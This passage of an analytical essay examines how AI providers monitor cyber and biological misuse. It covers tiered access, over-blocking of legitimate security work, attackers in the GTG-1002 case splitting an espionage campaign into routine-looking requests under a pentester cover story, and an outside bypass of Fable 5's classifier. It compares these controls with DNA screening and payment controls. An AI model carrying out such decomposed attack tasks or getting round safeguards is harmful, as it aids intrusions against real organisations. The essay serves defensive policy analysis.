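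Axios reported before the launch that OpenAI would limit Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the released version as limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review, with exploit creation blocked. According to OpenAI's system card, the monitor blocks users outside the company's trusted access programme, in particular, from using AI agents to search for flaws on a large scale and from developing exploits that chain several flaws together.

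The programme is called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August that OpenAI had divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work, and Red is for customers who imitate attackers to test a system. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed security tasks with its standard safeguards and with those for Blue users:

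| Task | Standard safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Imitating an attacker to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue access, Astra completed every task that involved finding, analysing or patching flaws. In a separate test of advanced cyber tasks, many of which Blue is not meant to allow, it fully completed only 3.5% of the requests.

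These figures approximate a false positive rate for matched benign requests. If the tasks that Astra completes for Blue users are legitimate, the standard safeguards prevent about 97% of the exploit demonstrations and 90% of the imitation attacks that it would otherwise complete. OpenAI intends this, because it wants professionals to verify their identity before they get such help. But a model can fail a task without refusing it, and the rates come from test tasks, so they don't show how often real security staff run into the safeguards.

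OpenAI added a more specialised model in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find exploitable flaws and confirm they are real, while staying within the limits researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that a limited number of Red customers got it first.

According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, organisations seeking access have to prove their identity, accept limits on what they may do and pass a review of their plans and security. Individual researchers need an invitation, an identity check and a physical security key. The key should make a stolen account harder to use, which matters because OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who take over a trusted user's identity.

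#### Watching accounts as well as requests

Tiered access guards particular capabilities, but OpenAI doesn't rely on it alone. Because of decomposition, the company also assesses cyber risk across whole campaigns.

Accounts that repeatedly try to chain exploits or search for flaws on a large scale can trigger a deeper review. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, use stricter refusals, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the user. The monitor also reads more context for users that OpenAI considers high-risk. Requests for guarded steps help OpenAI decide whose intent to examine, which should produce fewer false alarms than examining everyone's.

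Inviting a flagged user to apply for trusted access is a sensible response to uncertainty about their intent. A real security tester can then provide evidence missing from the conversation, such as an employer's confirmation, instead of losing the account.

Linking requests is harder when people use the model through another company's app. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier for each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. The identifier is optional, so linking requests to a person depends partly on the app's developer.

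Anthropic also keeps records that could help it infer an attacker's intent. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic retains data from both models for 30 days, partly to catch abuse spread over several requests. Anthropic therefore also holds honest customers' data for longer than some of them might like.

### How much honest security work the filters block

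Published figures are only a rough guide to how often Fable's filters block legitimate work. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK said Anthropic had reported a false positive rate of roughly 5% for Fable 5, but that their team's tests found significantly more blocks on legitimate security prompts.

Both could be right if the 5% covers all kinds of use, because the rate among security sessions could then be much higher. Biology filters can likewise affect biologists at a much higher rate than users overall.

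TechSpot reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Because both use the same underlying model, Fable's safeguards may explain the gap, which equals about one in 12 of the tasks that Mythos completes. Some of the gap could be due to chance, and some of the lost tasks may involve activities that Anthropic meant to block.

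Other blocks are clearly mistakes. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes a user who asked Fable 5.1 to log in to a cloud server. The system treated the request as high-risk and passed it to Opus 4.8, even though Fable had set up the account.

Fable 5.2 seems to block fewer requests unnecessarily. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic saw about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and considers the new safeguards just as robust. If both claims are correct, more than half of the old blocks were unnecessary. Only Anthropic has reported these results, and the drop could also mean that users have stopped asking for things they expect the filter to refuse.

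The new version still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, so the improvement mostly helps programmers whose work the old filter mistook for hacking. Professional testers still need access to Mythos for this work.

Some researchers doubt that the remaining restrictions are worthwhile. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports complaints that even Blue's limits put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is strongest for tasks that open models already do well, because restricting those tasks burdens defenders and barely slows attackers. It is weaker for tasks like Astra's browser attack, if no open model can do them as well.

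### An espionage campaign made of routine tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign in which attackers did most of their work through one provider. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions.

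The attackers presented individual requests as routine technical tasks. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Claude carried out the tasks without identifying the campaign's overall purpose. A stateless monitor would also have had difficulty identifying it.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It reported that the cover story hid the group long enough to launch its attacks, but that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. It also described thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any person could type. The speed may have contributed to the detection, but Anthropic doesn't say which signal triggered it.

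During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It did not say when the first malicious request arrived, so outsiders can't calculate how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed.

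#### Would guarding one stage have caught it sooner?

A guard on exploitation would probably have raised an alarm earlier, but this is an inference. Under the rules that Anthropic later wrote for Fable 5, the classifiers should block penetration testing and exploit development no matter what the user claims, which would have made the cover story much less useful. Such a guard can also act on the first request it recognises, without waiting for a pattern.

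The campaign's size would have made the attackers easier to catch, as in Redwood Research's calculation. If they asked for help with exploitation once for each of the 30 targets, a classifier that recognised only one such request in ten would have had about a 96% chance of blocking at least one. That assumes the misses were independent, but a disguise that worked for one target could have worked for all of them. Anthropic hasn't published the full set of requests, so outsiders can't test how many a classifier would recognise.

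An early alarm would not necessarily have identified the attackers. If honest testers were setting off the same alarm every day, a reviewer might have accepted the group's explanation. To make the alarm useful, Anthropic would have had to refuse all those testers or check their identities, as it now does for Mythos.

The campaign also may not have depended on scarce knowledge that a monitor could guard. According to the report, the group relied mainly on openly available testing tools and wrote little malware of its own. Claude seems to have contributed mainly speed and labour, which fits DeepMind's broader meaning of a bottleneck. A monitor that looked only for rare information might have missed the campaign, while one that blocked requests to carry out break-ins would have had more to detect. But a state-sponsored group might have responded by doing the guarded stage itself and using Claude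 for the rest.

Anthropic could warn the targets of the attempted break-ins because it had connected the requests and worked out whom the group was attacking. Refusing one stage of the attack would not have alerted them. A guard would probably have helped most by starting Anthropic's investigation sooner.

### A weakness that outsiders reported

Providers do not always learn about a problem from their own monitors. In June 2026, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5's safeguards found a way around them and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

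After learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using the models but couldn't reliably check anyone's nationality in real time. It therefore suspended access for every user, including those the order didn't cover, until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws and every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. By its account, the bypass gave an attacker almost no additional help. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

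The Amazon researchers found a weakness that an ordinary search for suspicious accounts might miss, because a request that gets past the classifier by looking harmless may also look harmless in the provider's records. Anthropic has since invited outside researchers to submit other possible bypasses.

### What incident reports leave out

A report such as Anthropic's on GTG-1002 is good evidence that attackers split their work into plausible requests, and that a provider can sometimes catch them. It can't show how often either happens, because the number of campaigns the provider missed is unknown.

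The reported cases are also unlikely to be typical. GTG-1002 attracted attention through sustained activity. Someone who asks for help with one hard step and then leaves would be much less likely to appear in a report. Published incidents could therefore make intent reconstruction look more effective than it is, because they exclude attackers who left too little evidence to infer their intent.

Much of the evidence comes from AI companies. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes the evidence that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations to these companies' security analyses. A company has reasons to publish cases in which its monitoring worked, and a dramatic case can advertise its model's capabilities. It also has a legitimate reason to keep some details of its detection methods secret. However, Anthropic's report includes the unflattering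 admission that Claude helped with successful break-ins.

Comparing two independent sets of records could give a rough estimate of the missing cases. Suppose a provider finds 20 campaigns that used its model, and investigators working for the victims find 30, with six campaigns on both lists. The investigators found six of the provider's 20, or 30%. If they found the same share of all campaigns, the total would be

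20 × 30 / 6 = 100

The two lists contain 44 different campaigns, so neither group would have found the other 56. The true number would probably be higher, because conspicuous campaigns are more likely to appear on both lists. The method also requires investigators to know which AI model an attacker used, and they often may not.

A provider could measure more directly how many attacks it misses by hiring testers to run harmless imitation campaigns from ordinary accounts, without warning its monitoring staff. It would know how many campaigns there were and how many its staff found. Some testers should imitate patient attackers who use several accounts and ask for very little, since incident reports are most likely to miss such attackers.

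## Gene synthesis screening and payment controls as precedents

Companies that make synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences before shipping them. Credit card networks can push a bank to close the account of a shop that sells counterfeits. Both controls guard a step that a wrongdoer needs, without first working out anyone's overall purpose. Researchers have tested both in the field, which is still rare for AI monitors.

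### Checking orders for DNA

Scientists buy custom DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, written as a string of letters that each stand for one nucleotide, or unit of DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls this step a critical control point because a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule there.

*Beyond sequence similarity* describes the usual check, in which software compares a DNA order with a database that includes known *sequences of concern*, chosen mainly by the organism they come from. If the closest match is a sequence of concern, the software flags the order. If not, the company can clear it. The company may also check the customer, for example by confirming an institutional email address and a delivery address. When an order is flagged, the company can ask the customer to prove a legitimate use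 rather than refuse the order outright. A virologist with good credentials may wait longer but can still get the DNA, much as vetted researchers get past the biology filters on AI models.

The sequence comparison used in screening often produces false alarms. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to a pathogen or toxin. This figure is a share of search results, so it doesn't mean that companies flag a third of legitimate orders. The problem may get worse. Chan and colleagues note that as scientists add relatives of known pathogens to the databases, BLAST becomes less able to distinguish a dangerous sequence from its harmless relatives.

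#### How many providers screen

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Those 69 are less than 10% of providers, but they could handle most of the world's orders if they include the largest companies. An attacker can choose where to buy, though, so the number of companies that don't screen matters more to them than those companies' market share.

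Companies also have a reason not to screen, because a provider that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner than competitors that pay for them, even though screening benefits everyone. Laws could remove this advantage, but as of June 2026 the US, the UK and the EU had no general legal duty to screen in force.

| Jurisdiction | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| US | Screening expectations linked to federal research funding; a May 2025 executive order told agencies to plan for wider screening; Congress was considering a mandate |
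| UK | Guidance from 2024 covers sequences, customers and benchtop machines, but compliance is voluntary |
| EU | The Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would make screening and the reporting of suspicious transactions compulsory |

#### Orders in pieces

A customer can order a long sequence as short fragments and join them later, which is a physical form of decomposition. The rules address this mainly by setting the length of the shortest fragment that screening software must be able to recognise. According to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 US framework calls for software that can recognise dangerous fragments of 200 nucleotides or more, and recommends lowering the threshold to 50 by October 2026.

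Screening shorter fragments makes it harder to hide a dangerous sequence by cutting it up, but shorter fragments are also more likely to appear in harmless organisms. Below some length, the software has to either flag many honest orders or let dangerous pieces through, and only the other orders or the customer's identity could help distinguish a dangerous order from an honest one.

No length limit can link orders placed with different companies. In a test that Zakaria and colleagues cite, 36 of 38 providers shipped fragments of a dangerous virus to a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. The 36 included 12 of 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who promise to screen orders. The customer checks evidently failed as well as the sequence checks, even though a company can find out that its customer has no laboratory without seeing other companies' orders.

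Chan and colleagues suggest that providers keep shared logs to detect orders split across providers. Others have proposed legal protection for companies that exchange information about suspicious customers. Such schemes would help link the records needed to reconstruct intent, but participation in the information-sharing initiatives is so far voluntary and uneven. Controls on materials can therefore run into the same difficulty as controls on knowledge when people can obtain what is controlled in small enough pieces.

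### A weakness found and repaired

Comparing sequences works only while dangerous sequences resemble known ones. AI tools for protein design can weaken that resemblance by proposing new sequences for proteins that may behave like the existing ones. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a study in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, tested whether screening software would recognise such variants of dangerous proteins, and thousands went undetected.

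*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the preprint of the same work by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that some of the original tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The software makers worked with the researchers to update their tools, which then detected an average of 97% of the variants that were most likely to work according to computer predictions.

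Not every variant in the remaining 3% would be dangerous, because a redesigned protein still has to function. In a later laboratory study with harmless proteins, the design tools seemed to have trouble producing variants that both worked and escaped the updated software. That evidence is about current design tools, which will probably improve.

In 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested whether the updated software could also recognise the variants from fragments. They cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 pieces of 25 to 200 nucleotides. Two of the four tools worked well on pieces as short as about 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. On a scale where 1 means every decision was right and 0 means no better than chance, the tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8 on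 50-nucleotide pieces, so a provider's protection depends a good deal on which tool it uses.

These results probably overstate how well the software would detect a real attack. At least three of the four tools had already recognised each redesigned sequence in the test when it was whole. The researchers also submitted all the pieces of a sequence as one order, and counted the sequence as caught if the tool flagged any piece. An attacker who split the pieces among several companies would give each company fewer chances to flag one.

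The repair is encouraging because many providers rely on a small number of screening tools, so a few software teams could fix the weakness for a large part of the industry, and they did so before anyone is known to have exploited it. Such updates cannot remove the limits of screening against a list of known dangers, however. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* points out that someone could in theory build a harmful construct without using any sequence from a pathogen.

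### Following spam to the bank

Most defences against spam work by filtering email. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) instead studied what a spammer needs to make money. Somebody has to send the message, register a web address, run the site, take the customer's card payment and ship the goods. They wanted to find the stage with the fewest alternatives.

Researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and followed them to the shops they advertised, which sold medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. Most of the shops belonged to *affiliate programs*, which handle sales and pay spammers a commission for bringing in customers. The researchers then bought goods from the main programs and worked with the bank that had issued their cards to find out which banks received the money. Payments for the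 76 purchases with full records went to only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam advertising them.

| What the spammer needs | How concentrated it was | Finding a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | One registrar had almost 40% of the addresses | Under $1 for many addresses, from about 900 accredited registrars |
| Web hosting | A few hosts served a large share of the spam | Thousands of hosting companies, available on demand |
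| Bank that accepts card payments | Three banks handled over 95% | Days or weeks, with set-up fees and few willing banks |

The registrars show why concentration alone isn't enough. Closing every address at the largest registrar would have disrupted almost 40% of the spam-advertised addresses, but the spammers could have replaced them through another registrar for a few dollars. The banks also had high coverage, but they were harder to replace because a seller who lost one had to persuade another to take on a risky customer.

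Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served the spam trade. A few undercover purchases would keep a list of those banks up to date, and a defender could update it faster than a seller could open a new account. They called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community". The proposal also didn't depend on a bank in Azerbaijan or Latvia agreeing to help, because payments would be refused on the buyer's side, where Western law applies.

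### What happened when accounts closed

The idea was tested in practice the next year. Owners of medicine and software brands had begun buying counterfeits of their own products and reporting the sellers to the card networks. The network traced the payment to the seller's bank and demanded that the bank act, under threat of fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programs for about two years by making 429 successful purchases, and obtained records of about 170 complaints.

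In all but a few cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. To see what the sellers did next, the researchers compared accounts that fell out of use after a complaint with those that did so without one.

| The researchers' next purchase from the same program | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
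| Did not succeed again | 18% | 21% |

After a complaint, the seller usually moved to another bank and only occasionally went out of business. Moving was still expensive, because banks that accept risky shops commonly hold back 10% of revenue for three to six months, and a seller dropped for misconduct can lose that money, in many cases over $1 million. The undercover purchase that starts the process costs a few tens of dollars.

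The totals combine two trades with very different results. After a complaint, purchases stopped succeeding for six of 16 counterfeit software accounts, or 38%, compared with 18% without a complaint. For medicines, the figure was 13% with a complaint and 18% without, so these figures provide no evidence that complaints put drug sellers out of business. The groups are small, and the complaints were not assigned at random. But other evidence also suggests that complaints disrupted software sales. One program told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that every program of its kind had shut.

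McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to persistence. One software manufacturer had pursued every program and every new account those programs opened, which made the programs unviable customers for any bank. The campaign against drug sellers was less thorough, and their trade was larger and more profitable. The researchers concluded that closing accounts "here and there" raises the sellers' costs but doesn't persuade them to quit.

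#### How the sellers adapted

To keep investigators out, some sellers telephoned new customers or asked for identity documents, which also put off real buyers. One spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Two programs that sold software dropped the complaining company's products, so that it no longer had the right to complain, and kept selling other companies' software through the same banks.

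Drug sellers also began to disguise their payments. Card payments carry a code for the type of shop, and in 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy purchases had the correct one. After Visa tightened its rules, nearly half of the codes were wrong over an eight-month period, and close to 70% were wrong in the last two months. A false code makes the payment harder to recognise, but it breaks the bank's rules, so many banks close the account as soon as they discover the false code, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

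Other payment methods were poor substitutes at the time. Software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, by all accounts without success. More people now know how to pay with cryptocurrency, so the same campaign might work less well today. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, later found that a payment intervention could also limit services that knock websites offline for a fee.

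### Why knowledge is harder to guard

Payment controls worked under favourable conditions. A few banks served nearly the whole trade, a new account was slow and costly to get, and every purchase left a record that identified the seller's bank. The sellers also had to deal with strangers, so investigators could buy from them. Two card networks, Visa and Mastercard, had contracts that let them fine every bank involved.

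DNA screening has some of these advantages. A sequence is definite enough for software to compare with a list, and most laboratories buy from specialist companies. But there are hundreds of providers, and no equivalent of a card network can fine one in another country. The public evidence that screening works is correspondingly weaker. The card campaign nearly ended a trade, whereas 36 of 38 DNA companies failed the test with the fictitious customer.

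Help from an AI model differs from both because the attacker may need it only once. Suppose 100 attackers each have a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard. If the safeguard protects a material that each attacker must obtain separately, one succeeds on average. If it protects information, there is a 63% chance that at least one attacker gets it. If that attacker then shares it with the other 99, an average of 63 attackers end up with the information.

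This is the worst case, because it assumes that the attackers cooperate and that one answer suits them all. A lot of valuable help is specific to one attacker or target. Advice on why one person's experiment failed may be useless to someone who made a different mistake, and an attack written for one company's network may not work on another. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, Claude mostly supplied labour, which the attackers would need again for each new target. Such help is more like a card payment than a recipe, because the attacker has to come back to the provider for it.

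#### Models that anyone can download

An attacker may also avoid the provider altogether. Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. Chan and colleagues write that the developer's safeguards then become unenforceable, because it can no longer monitor use, withdraw access or screen the answers. Researchers have also shown that further training can remove the refusals built into such models. An open model weakens bottleneck monitoring in the same way that a bank would weaken payment controls if it accepted any seller and no card network could fine it.

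Many specialised biology tools are already open. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. The survey found no correlation between how useful a tool was for misuse and how easy it was to get, which suggests that developers rarely weigh the danger when deciding on access.

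The prospects are better for general-purpose models. Only a few companies offer the most capable ones, and AISI estimates that open models are four to eight months behind. Until an open model catches up, those companies resemble the three banks, since an attacker who needs the newest capability has few other places to go. Delaying attackers by six months can help if defenders use the time, for example to find and fix software flaws before criminals can find them as easily. It helps much less against a danger that nobody can fix in six months.

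Benchtop synthesisers pose a similar problem for DNA screening because they make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside company receives the order. But manufacturers still have to make and sell the machines, and a law can require built-in screening, as the EU's proposal would. Owners might tamper with the screening, though a machine is far harder to copy than a file. Controls on materials therefore keep some value even against someone who gets every instruction from a downloaded model.

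### Whether to guard the model or what comes after it

If knowledge is so hard to contain, defenders might do better to focus elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, because harmful requests can look the same as benign ones. A phishing email reads like an ordinary email, and the harm comes from the linked web page or the attachment, which the model never receives. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can be used to check those links and attachments, and they work just as well when a person wrote the message.

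They make a similar argument about biology. They argue that the information is easy to find, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing organisms safely and spreading them. They add that most of the questions an attacker would ask are about general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of never helping one. The laboratory trial with novices supports the point about physical work. The claim about information has held up less well, because the essay predates models that outperform most experts at troubleshooting experiments, and that kind of help isn't readily available online.

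Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also see one advantage in keeping models on a company's servers, because the company can review an account afterwards. An analyst can read hundreds of requests together and may already know that an attack took place, which makes judging intent much easier than it is when each request arrives. This argument for reconstructing intent after the fact is persuasive where the attacker kept to one account and catching someone later still does some good.

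Catching someone after a pandemic has begun would do very little good. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, agree that later defences are usually better, because they interfere less with honest use. A company that stops a model from writing about violence also stops it from helping novelists, while a rule against sharing a harmful image affects only that image. But they argue for restricting what the model will do when some or all of three conditions hold:

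1. The possible harm is especially severe.
2. Other defences don't work well enough alone.
3. The company can restrict the capability without affecting many honest users.

The number of successful attacks that a guard on the model prevents depends heavily on the number and strength of the later defences. Suppose there are 1,000 attempted attacks, and each later defence stops 80% of those that reach it. Without the guard, eight attacks succeed if there are three later defences, and 200 succeed if there is only one. A guard that stops half of the attempts at the start therefore prevents four successful attacks in the first case and 100 in the second. It refuses the same honest users in both cases.

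Phishing resembles the example with three defences, since a filter can catch the message, a browser can block the page, and a bank can stop the payment. For a biological weapon, DNA screening is one of the few later points where somebody outside the attacker's group might notice, and it is currently unreliable. Its two main checks, on the sequence and on the customer, failed together in the test with the fictitious organisation, so they shouldn't be counted as two independent defences.

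That is a reason to restrict biological knowledge at the model, even though the restrictions will sometimes fail, and also to fund DNA synthesis screening. The argument is weaker for ordinary cybercrime, where there are more defences after the model and more honest people want the same help. It is stronger for an attack on a power or water system, if a working exploit would leave the operator little chance to stop the damage.
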